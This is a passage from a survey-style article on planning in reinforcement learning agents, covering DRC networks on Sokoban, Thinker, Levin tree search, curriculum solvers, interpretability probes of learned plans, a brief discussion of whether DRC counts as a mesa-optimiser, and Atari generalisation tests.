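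Given extra time, the networks solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium levels. This result comes from five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 levels. A flat LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, plausibly because the better network no longer needed extra time for many of them.

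DRC makes a fixed number of passes per move, so it uses as much computation on an obvious push as on a critical one. *Looped Actor* (2026) addresses this with a network that repeats its layers and learns when to stop. Its experiments, which include Boxoban, are designed to separate the benefit of looping from that of learning when to stop, rather than to set a record.

### Does it plan?

Planning is usually defined as using a model of the environment to consider possible futures before choosing an action. DRC has no explicit model, so by that definition it seems not to plan. Guez and colleagues object that this definition depends on the mechanism and ignores the result. If someone trained a network to copy a planning program almost perfectly, it would seem odd to deny that the network plans just because nobody can point to a simulator inside it.

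"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" proposes judging planning by an agent's behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new situations from an enormous range of possibilities, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. DRC solves new levels and does better when given extra steps to think. When both were trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s performance also dropped much less on new levels than that of the smaller DRC(1,1).

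An agent might pass these tests by using learned rules of thumb rather than planning, a possibility that Bush and colleagues raise for DRC. The plain convolutional network solved 92% of the new levels, but few people would conclude from that alone that it plans. A network could also learn efficiently from few levels because its structure suits a game played on a grid.

The gain from thinking steps is better evidence of planning, since a fixed set of reflexes wouldn't benefit from more time, but it isn't conclusive. DRC's memory is empty at the start of a level, and information needs several updates to cross the board, so extra passes might help the network recognise a familiar pattern without comparing possible futures. The behavioural tests show that DRC has abilities a planner should have, but researchers have to examine the computation inside the network to find out how it produces them.

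### An agent that learns how to search

An agent's planning is much easier to observe if it takes place in a simulator outside the policy network. The designers of I2A decided which rollouts to run, whereas *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent decide. The agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real move. At each imaginary step, it picks an action to simulate and chooses whether to continue from the resulting position or return to the real one. It has to return after five steps in a row because the model's predictions become less reliable.

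The program gives the agent a summary of fewer than 100 numbers, so the agent does not have to remember everything it has tried. The summary includes the average and best return found after each action and how often the agent has tried it. Only real moves earn rewards, so imaginary moves increase the agent's reward only if they lead to better real ones. The agent learns both kinds of move together, again using IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic method.

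The share of Sokoban levels solved rose quickly:

| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, from the original paper | 80% | 93% |
| Best of the other agents compared | 21% | 45% |

The same actor-critic method without the model solved 57% of levels after 50 million frames. MuZero was among the agents that solved 45% or less, although Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agent eventually solved 97% of its levels. Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 million frames, and DRC took a billion frames to reach 99%, so the table is better evidence of how fast the agents learn than of how good they can become.

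Counting frames also favours Thinker, because it ignores the extra computation needed to take 20 steps for each real move and to train a model. However, ten steps per move were enough for Thinker's best results, whereas an earlier Monte Carlo tree search had needed about 2,000 simulations to do well at Sokoban. With only two steps per move, one imaginary and one real, Thinker beat the agent without a model.

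The learned search differed from standard methods. For example, the agent returned to the real position when an imagined push had made the level unsolvable, whereas Monte Carlo tree search returns when it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. Planning still helped at the end of training, since performance fell when the team removed it and let the agent rely on a policy learned from the same games.

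Thinker also raised the median Atari score after 200 million frames from 102% to 261%. It helped most in shooting games, where predicting fast-moving objects is useful. It gave no benefit in *Q\*bert*, where the player makes a meaningful choice only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan contains just one decision.

### Learned rules and ordinary search

Sokoban's rules are much easier to learn than good play. Dittadi, Bolander and Winther (2018), in *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, trained an agent to predict the results of its moves on a single level with six boxes. A move can change only the squares near the player, so the agent used four small networks, one per direction, that each predicted only a 5 × 5 patch of the board. After about 60,000 steps, an ordinary search program using these predictions could solve most new levels, even on much larger boards.

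This is far less practice than the hundreds of millions of steps in the other experiments, but the task was also easier, because the program gave the agent the player's location and could check whether a position was a solution. Dittadi and colleagues also ignored how long the search took, and on their largest boards they added a hand-written heuristic to keep the search manageable. Their result shows that the rules are a small part of the problem and that most of the difficulty is in choosing which sequences of moves to examine.

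A learned policy can guide that choice. Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced, uses the exact rules to explore sequences of moves and a trained policy to decide their order. It always continues the sequence with the lowest

cost = d / π

where d is the number of moves in the sequence and π is the probability that the policy would play all of them. A search that simply took the most probable sequence first could go wrong. If the policy gave a probability of one half to entering a loop and was then certain to stay in it, the search would follow the loop forever and never try an alternative with a probability of a quarter. Dividing by the probability while counting the moves makes a long sequence more expensive, so the search eventually turns to the alternative.

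The formula also limits the search to at most d / π positions before it finds a solution with d moves and probability π. When it reaches a solution of cost C, no sequence it has tried is longer than C times its own probability. The probabilities of the different branches add up to at most 1, so their total length can't exceed C.

Suppose a solution has 40 moves and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 95%. The whole solution has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the search needs to examine at most about 310 positions. If the policy gives one of those moves only 1%, the limit rises to about 30,000. If it gives every move 50%, the limit is 44 trillion. Search can therefore make up for an occasional correct move that the policy rates as unlikely, but not for a policy that gives correct moves low probabilities throughout the solution.

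The policy in the experiment came from A3C and solved about 65% of levels when it played alone. These are some of the results on 1,000 unfiltered test levels:

| Method | Levels solved | Positions examined (millions) | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, one attempt per level | 669 | 0.09 | 41 |
| Policy, up to 200 attempts per level | 881 | 5.8 | 48 |
| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 6.6 | 40 |
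| Levin tree search, 1% random moves mixed in | 1,000 | 5.0 | 40 |
| LAMA, a general-purpose planner | 1,000 | 3.2 | 52 |

Replaying the policy up to 200 times took nearly as much work as the systematic search but left 119 levels unsolved, because the policy kept making the same mistakes. Adding a little randomness helped the search by raising the probability of moves to which the policy had given almost none. With equal probabilities for all moves and a limit of 100,000 positions per level, the same search solved only 88 levels.

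LAMA, which needs no training, examined fewer positions in total than Levin tree search, but only because of two levels. On the other 998, Levin tree search examined 2.7 million positions and LAMA 3.1 million. The policy that Levin tree search uses had never solved the hardest levels during training, so it guided the search poorly on them.

Guez and colleagues later ran Levin tree search on the hard Boxoban levels, using a small DRC(1,1) as its policy. The search solved 94% of the levels in 10 hours, while the nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes without searching. If both times cover all 3,332 levels, the search took about eleven seconds per level and the network less than one. The search also had the exact rules, which the network did not. Explicit search was still useful on the levels where the best network did worst, for someone with the time and a simulator.

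Laurent Orseau and Levi Lelis later improved this kind of search by adding a learned estimate h of the moves still needed, which changes the cost to (d + h) / π, as *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) explains. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) replaced the neural network with a simpler statistical model borrowed from data compression. For a fixed set of solutions, training this model is guaranteed to approach the best possible settings, whereas training a neural network has no such guarantee. The simpler model compared favourably with the network on Boxoban. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) lets the search restart from positions along the way, though its Sokoban example is a rough calculation on a level designed to show the idea.

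### One hard level at a time

Many levels written for people have more than a dozen boxes. An agent that starts by playing randomly would never solve one, so it would have no solutions to learn from.

Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on easier versions of the level they wanted it to solve. They kept the walls but only two of the boxes and two of the targets, chosen at random, and trained the network on many such combinations. When it stopped improving, they moved on to three boxes, and so on up to the full level. This sequence of tasks from easy to hard is called a curriculum.

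The network proposed pushes and estimated how many were left. Much as in AlphaZero, a Monte Carlo tree search used these outputs, running 1,600 simulations per push. The program could identify legal pushes, but it had none of the hand-written tests for hopeless positions that Sokoban solvers normally use.

Some of the easier versions have no solution, for example when the program picks a box and a target from two rooms separated by a wall. The team therefore added a box when the success rate had not risen for five rounds of training, rather than when it reached a fixed level.

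They tested the method on six levels that a public benchmark listed as unsolved by four leading solvers. Each program had 24 hours, and the learning method also had five graphics processors:

| Level | Curriculum learning | Sokolution, a specialised solver |
|---|---|---|
| XSokoban 29 | 9.1 hours | Failed |
| Sasquatch 29 | Failed | Failed |
| Sasquatch 30 | Failed | Failed |
| Sasquatch3 18 | 14.9 hours | Failed |
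| Sasquatch7 48 | 23.4 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Grigr2001 2 | 22.1 hours | Failed |

The general-purpose planner FF failed on all six. On XSokoban 29, which has 16 boxes, the network could solve the full level once it had mastered versions with 13. There are about 166 million ways to choose eight boxes and eight targets from 16 of each, but the number of starting positions the program explored stayed roughly the same as the number of boxes grew. The network must have applied much of what it learned from those positions to ones it had not explored.

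As it learned to handle more boxes, its success on versions with few boxes declined. The method also trains a new network for every level, so it doesn't produce an agent that can play other levels.

A follow-up, *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), chose the difficulty automatically and trained on a mixture of unsolved levels. It solved 179 of 225 hard levels, compared with 31 for the earlier method. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) reported that a search guided by policy and value networks could solve, in ten minutes, 69% of the hard levels that the solver Sokolution had failed to solve in two hours. The policy network was a better guide than the value network's estimate of the remaining distance, partly because it was better at recognising dead ends.

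A curriculum can solve many moderately hard Sokoban levels without deep learning, though a neural network may still help on the hardest ones. *Solving Sokoban with curriculum learning* describes Curry, a solver that uses a curriculum but no neural network. To choose a push, Curry looks through its solutions to versions of the level with one box fewer, finds the position in each solution that has the most boxes in the same places as the current position, and counts which pushes followed. Given an hour per level on a single processor core, it solved 73 of the 90 levels in XSokoban, the classic test set. Its author estimates that this takes about 1/1,200 of the computation that Feng's method uses. But this early version of Curry couldn't solve levels as hard as those Feng's method solved, and its author suspected that "the deep-networks are smarter after all".

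### Specialised solvers

People have written Sokoban solvers by hand since the 1990s, and these programs are still the benchmark on large levels. According to the lecture slides *Sokoban* (1999), solutions to the classic levels take between 97 and 674 pushes, and there are around 10⁹⁸ possible positions. A Boxoban level has at most about 38 million positions, and its limit of 120 steps would be too short for most of the classic levels, even with perfect play.

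Early progress came from building knowledge of the game into the search. *Application-Dependent Techniques I* (1999) reports that a standard search algorithm solved none of the 90 XSokoban levels within 20 million positions. Adding techniques one after another, such as tables of deadlocks and rules for moving a box through a tunnel in a single step, raised the number solved to 53. The biggest jump, from 24 to 48, came from searching for small groups of boxes that block one another.

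In 2020, Yaron Shoham's solver Festival became the first to solve all 90 XSokoban levels. Its method, described in *The FESS Algorithm* (Shoham and Schaeffer), measures progress by a few hand-chosen features of a position and favours moves that improve them. Meger's *XSokoban* (2022) counted four solvers that could solve the whole set, including Sokolution and a later version of Curry.

Feng's method solved XSokoban 29, which Sokolution could not solve in 2020, but hand-written solvers can now solve it too. The larger collection of hard levels in the later papers is better evidence that learned guidance can beat a particular specialised solver, though those papers compare it mainly with Sokolution, not Festival.

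Networks that play without any search are still far from this standard. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on 20 small levels from the hand-designed Sokoban Jr set. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none of the 11 levels for which the paper lists scores. Agents trained with ACCEL, which builds new training levels by altering earlier ones that the agent could still learn from, solved the first level every time, the fourth 30% of the time and the last never.

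## What the Sokoban network computes before it moves

Either planning or very good rules of thumb could explain DRC's success at Sokoban and its gain from extra thinking steps. To find out which, researchers at the University of Cambridge and at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, examined the numbers inside trained DRC networks. They found that the networks store the routes of future pushes square by square, often dozens of moves ahead. It is less clear whether the process that produces these routes counts as search, and some of the same researchers have given different answers.

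### Reading a plan from the network's memory

While a network runs, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from these activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

A probe may be accurate because it computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. For example, if a box stands in a corridor with a target to its right, the board alone is enough to guess which way the box will go. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw board and compare the two. The network may also contain the information without using it. To rule that out, researchers have to perform an intervention, in which they change the activations and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

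Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) network that solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. They guessed that a network that plans would store two facts about each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction
- whether the player will push a box off the square again, and in which direction

Each fact can take one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the team could label the squares only after each level was over.

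Their smallest probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square. The table gives its results for the second of the three layers, averaged from the published F1 scores for the five answers. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. A probe that predicted "never" for every square would score just under 0.2.

| What the probe saw | Player's direction | Box's direction |
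|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the network's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the network's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The network's memory at a single square predicted later play far better than the contents of nine squares of the board did. Adding the memory at the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the prediction, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

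To test whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes took a whole layer as input, they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network stores its plan more as directions tied to places on the board than as a sequence of moves.

### Watching the plan form

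DRC(3,3) makes three passes before each move, and the team could decode the arrows after every pass. In some levels, a line of arrows grew forward from a box, while in others it grew backward from a target until it reached a box. Several lines could grow during the same pass.

The first plan sometimes had flaws, such as sending two boxes to the same target or requiring the player to stand somewhere it couldn't reach. In the published examples, the arrows then changed to a workable route within a few passes or moves. The network also drew routes on boards with no player, though on some of these boards the finished plan later vanished, and nobody has explained why. When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in some cases but not others.

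Bush and colleagues designed these levels and chose which ones to show, so we can't tell from the pictures how often any of this happens. An average over 1,000 levels is better evidence. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the fifteen extra passes.

A further test used levels in which the obvious first push was a mistake. A box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocked the corridor for good. If the plan has to extend back from the far end before it can affect the first move, longer corridors should need more thinking time, and they did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. It is not obvious why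 a network that only recognised familiar patterns would need an extra step for every four squares.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the network's memory. If g is the set of activations at a square and wₖ is the probe's weights for answer k, the change is

g′ = g + wₖ

They did this in 200 levels where the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in another 200 where one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The team added "never" to the squares along the short way and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random weights of similar size:

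| Layer changed | Player's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls' results varied very widely from one set of random weights to another, so their averages are rough. Still, disturbing the short path was sometimes enough to send the agent along the long one. The real weights worked much more often than the random ones, especially in the third layer. Without the "never" part, success rates fell, more for the player's paths than for the boxes' routes.

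The team also built 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Adding an arrow to the network that led the player into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, replaced the missing computation and let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

The arrows and the benefit of thinking steps also appeared at around the same point in training. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could read a saved version's plan, the more extra medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

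Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of these tests on their own DRC(3,3), which they had trained for two billion steps. They used the hard Boxoban levels and left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. Their box probe read all three layers at a square and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They also intervened more exactly, raising the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level and reducing the scores for the other answers to zero, rather than adding a fixed amount. On average, the agent then pushed the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the chosen push would have stuck a box against a wall, and the agent tended to avoid such pushes even after the intervention. The team therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them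 worked without an obvious deadlock. By this best-case measure, the success rate was 82.5%.

The same test for the player's own direction succeeded at most 20.7% of the time, although Bush and colleagues had steered the player's path almost at will. The difference probably comes from the levels. In their levels, the player had a long walk to the boxes with nothing to push on the way. On ordinary levels, the player spends much of its time pushing a box, and the box's route then determines where the player goes.

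A network doesn't need recurrence to form these plans. Both teams found similar plans in ResNets, which keep no memory between moves. In these networks, the plan improved from layer to layer within a single step instead of from pass to pass.

### Pacing

At the start of a level, DRC's player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Every step lowers the score by 0.1 points, so training should have removed this behaviour unless it helped in some way. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it gives the network more time to compute, since the network makes three more passes with every step.

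They recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. On the hard levels, they compared steps in cycles with steps taken at the same point in other levels. The plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the comparison steps (an F1 of 51% against 68%), but it then improved faster (by 0.96 points per step against 0.60). Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed exactly the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels.

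All of this fits the explanation, but the cycles might still be accidents of poor planning. So the team trained new networks with a no-op action, which leaves the player in place. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. If the cycles serve to gain time, no-ops with a smaller penalty should replace them without changing the total time spent waiting. There is no reason for the cycles to decline as the no-op penalty shrinks if they are accidents.

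The agents used the no-op more often when its penalty was smaller, while the total steps spent on no-ops and cycles stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is good evidence that most of the cycles serve as waiting. The remaining cycles may well be accidents. But the networks in this experiment solved only 60% to 70% of the medium levels, and each setting had three training runs.

The extra time matters because an early mistake can't be undone. On levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon without them. However, a probe for whether the player was in a cycle did poorly, with an F1 of 31%, so there is no sign that the network represents its own waiting. Training seems to have rewarded circling when the plan is unfinished, which doesn't require the network to represent that it needs more time.

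### How the network builds a route

Probes can detect a plan without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) traces that process through the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from the earlier FAR.AI work.

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand. They found 20 that mark where a box will be pushed in one direction, 10 that do the same for the player's moves, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. A high number at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed down. The researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

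The following board is a simplified version of one of their examples. The box can reach the target by two equally short routes:

```
board      down first   right first
######     ######       ######
#@   #     #    #       #    #
# $  #     # ↓  #       # →→↓#
#  # #     # ↓# #       #  #↓#
#   .#     # →→.#       #   .#
######     ######       ######
```

The network's first filters start routes at boxes and targets. They raise the "down" and "right" channels at the box, since it could move in either direction. They also raise "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, because a box could reach the target from either square.

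**Extending them.** Small filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then spread these values from square to square. With rows r counted from the top and columns c from the left, the forward step for "down" is roughly

down(r + 1, c) ← w₁ · down(r, c) + w₂ · right(r + 1, c − 1)

A box pushed down from row r lands in row r + 1, so the route can continue from there. The second term lets a route that has been running right turn downward. Since w₁ is larger than w₂, routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Other filters extend routes backward from the target. On this board, the two ends of each route meet after only a few squares.

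These filters encode where a box ends up after a push. DRC has learned part of what a world model would contain, although it was never trained to predict the next board.

**Choosing between them.** Both routes are now active, and "down" and "right" have similar values at the box. Further filters make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. This is known as winner-takes-all. Here "down" wins only because its weights are slightly larger. On a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions.

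**Abandoning a dead end.** Suppose a wall on the square to the left of the target blocks the route that goes down first. The network gives the wall a negative value in the "right" channel, and the extension filters carry that value back along the route, as they would a positive one. The arrows weaken, starting from the far end, until "down" is no longer the strongest direction at the box and "right" can replace it.

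To test this last step, the researchers took 512 levels and looked for moments when part of a route faded next to a negative square. When they made the negative value positive, the route survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for channels that store near-future moves. Negative values in the near-future channels have other uses, including choosing between directions, which may explain the lower figure. In one large level, the same change made the route extend straight through a wall.

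The network has near-future channels for moves in roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. It keeps them separate because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A near-future channel represents the first push while a long-term channel stores the second. When the first push is over, the second is transferred to the near-future channel.

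Finally, the network turns box routes into a move. The player's channels copy each box's route, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box, and add a path from the player to the box. Another set of channels picks out the direction stored at the player's current square, and the last layers turn it into an action. Changing those channels produced the intended move about 99% of the time. Changing the box channels did so in 86.3% of cases, slightly better than the best earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

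### How much of the network this explains

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they remember should do more damage than erasing the rest. At every step, the researchers reset the stored values in a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board:

| Channels reset | Number | Fall in the share of medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
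| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

There are more path channels than other channels, so the middle row compares equal numbers of each. Resetting the path channels still did about four times as much damage. But the test measures only what a channel carries over from earlier steps. The channels that pick the next move are essential, yet they are among the 37 that seemed to matter little, because the network can refill them immediately.

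Taufeeque and colleagues then examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from different random weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each predicted later moves, and found between 28 and 36 planning channels per network. All four networks had the same kind of extension filters. The team also reports winner-takes-all connections in all four networks in the paper's summary, but only in "most networks" in the detailed account. These results replicate the structure, but the team didn't repeat the experiments on dead ends in the other networks, and the automatic labels agreed only moderately well with the ones they had assigned by hand.

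In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The rest of training strengthened the connections without changing the pattern.

The researchers could find no meaning for 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also cannot explain what makes the network leave one box half-delivered and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving an obstacle slightly, or starting the player one square away, sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

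### Is it search?

In the 2025 revision of their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not do this. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held two plans at once or compared them.

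They had used a probe for value to look for such a comparison. Given a whole layer, the probe predicted the critic's estimate of the return almost perfectly. But it did nearly as well with simple averages over the board, so the critic may just be counting the squares the player still has to visit. Probes on single squares showed no separate values for separate plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to do to solve it. That result doesn't prove much, because different levels can be hard for different search methods.

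Bush and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from similar probes. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. They describe DRC's method as strongly resembling a bidirectional search that extends many routes in parallel. Their evidence for evaluation is mainly that the network replaced bad plans with better ones, which could also happen if it simply corrected its first guess.

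The path-channel study found two rival routes active at the same time and connections that select one of them, both of which the earlier FAR.AI work had missed. The disagreement therefore reflects a change in the evidence more than a dispute between two camps, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three papers. The latest paper is not quite consistent, describing bidirectional search in its main text but a "planning-like algorithm" in its abstract.

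The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had higher activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

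This can still count as search, because a simple bidirectional search, which grows outward from both ends, also returns the first route that connects without estimating a reward. By that standard, DRC searches for box routes, because it extends alternatives, rejects blocked ones and selects one that reaches a target. The evidence doesn't yet meet the stricter definition in the earlier paper, because activation is a poor proxy for predicted value.

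Solving a Sokoban level takes more than finding a route for each box. The hard part is often the order of the pushes, since one box can block another or cut off the player. Bush and colleagues' corridor levels show that the network can take such conflicts into account. Nobody has yet explained how it does this, or shown that it compares complete solutions.

### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The idea worries AI safety researchers because the system's goal might differ from the one that training rewarded. In 2024, a forum post for the first FAR.AI paper, *Pacing Outside the Box*, called DRC a mesa-optimiser, when the evidence was mostly about its behaviour. The path-channel paper goes further and says that its findings settle whether mesa-optimisers that act in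 an environment exist.

Training gave DRC a procedure that connects boxes to targets on boards the network has never seen, and the interventions show that this procedure controls what the agent does. DRC therefore plans, if planning means any learned process that finds ways to reach a goal.

A network can count as a learned optimizer even if its range of goals is narrow. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR.AI, describes a small network that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends. Its author calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to support many conclusions about more capable systems. DRC uses a more elaborate method, but its range of goals is hardly wider. Fixed filters start its routes at boxes and targets, and the experiments changed those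 routes without giving the network a different goal.

The paper's evidence that the network has a goal of its own is even weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the path channels as a learned value function, and point out that it ignores the penalty for each step that the training reward included. They regard this difference as harmless, and it is doubtful that it amounts to a different goal at all. The network normally takes short routes, and it preferred a longer one only after the researchers had written half-finished routes into its memory. A navigation program that sometimes returns a slow route has an imperfect method rather than a goal of driving further.

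DRC is therefore a good example of learned route-finding that researchers can inspect in unusual detail, and it meets the broad definition of a mesa-optimiser. But the evidence doesn't show that it weighs outcomes against an objective of its own, which is the behaviour the term was meant to warn about.

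## What happens when a familiar Atari game is changed

Almost all the Atari results so far come from networks tested on the one game they were trained on. Random starts and sticky actions vary the timing, but the rules, colours and layout stay the same. Such a test can show that a network plays well, but not which features of the game it relies on, because features that always occur together in training also occur together in the test.

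### A shortcut in Pong

In *Pong*, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are usually at about the same height. An agent could learn to move its own paddle to the height of the ball or to the height of the opponent's paddle, and either rule would win. Following the opponent's paddle is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works only because of a coincidence in the training game.

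In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that PPO agents trained on *Pong* learn to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made that paddle invisible but left it playing as before, an agent that had scored highly in the normal game failed to catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player.

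### Rearranged Breakout

Other researchers had already tested agents on new layouts. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C on 200,000 frames of their own version of *Breakout*. They then tested it, with no further training, on versions in which the ball and paddle worked as before but the layout differed. They compared it with their own method, the Schema Network:

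| Version | A3C | A3C with object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| A group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A Schema Network learns the game's rules of cause and effect instead of a policy. Each rule, or schema, lists conditions that must all hold for an event to follow, such as a ball touching a brick of a certain colour and the player gaining a point. Several schemas can predict the same event:

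event = (A₁ and B₁ and …) or (A₂ and B₂ and …)

The program chooses its moves by finding the earliest reward that seems reachable and working backwards to the actions that would produce it. When the paddle moves up a few pixels, the schemas are still true, so the program only has to calculate different moves. It scored 36.3 on the standard layout and about the same with the higher paddle or the extra wall.

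The comparison is weaker evidence about A3C. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the standard layout, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered its scores. Training also used only a thousandth of the usual 200 million frames. The Schema Network also had a lot of help, because its input identified every part of every brick, wall, paddle and ball, and its learning method assumed a game without chance. But giving A3C object labels did not close the gap. They clearly helped it in only two of the four versions, and it still scored far below the Schema Network in all four.

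### The games' own alternative modes

Researchers who design their own variants might choose ones that suit their method. Many Atari cartridges avoid this problem because they came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which the games' designers had added to entertain people. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used 13 such versions of four games. They trained DQN on each game's default version for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play, and tested it on the other nine versions. For comparison, they also trained a new network on each of those nine for the same time. These are averages of five runs, with sticky actions:

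| Changed version | Default game | Same network, changed game | New network trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| *Freeway*, the same with harsher collisions | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| *Freeway*, cars that change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| *Hero*, starting at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| *Hero*, starting at a later level | 9,034 | 34 | 326 |
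| *Breakout*, invisible bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields and a wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| *Space Invaders*, invisible aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. In heavier traffic, the trained network averaged 0.2 crossings per game, while a player that only held the joystick up averaged 5.0. When Farebrother and colleagues tested the network at intervals during training, its scores in the two heavy-traffic versions first rose and then fell. The network first learned something useful for *Freeway* in general, then became more specialised in the default traffic as training continued.

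*Hero* looks like an even clearer failure. The agent could reach at least level 3 from the beginning, but it scored almost nothing when it started at level 5, even though that level adds very few new game mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early mazes. The evidence is suggestive, but the agent also had little or no practice on level 5.

### Versions that are easier for people

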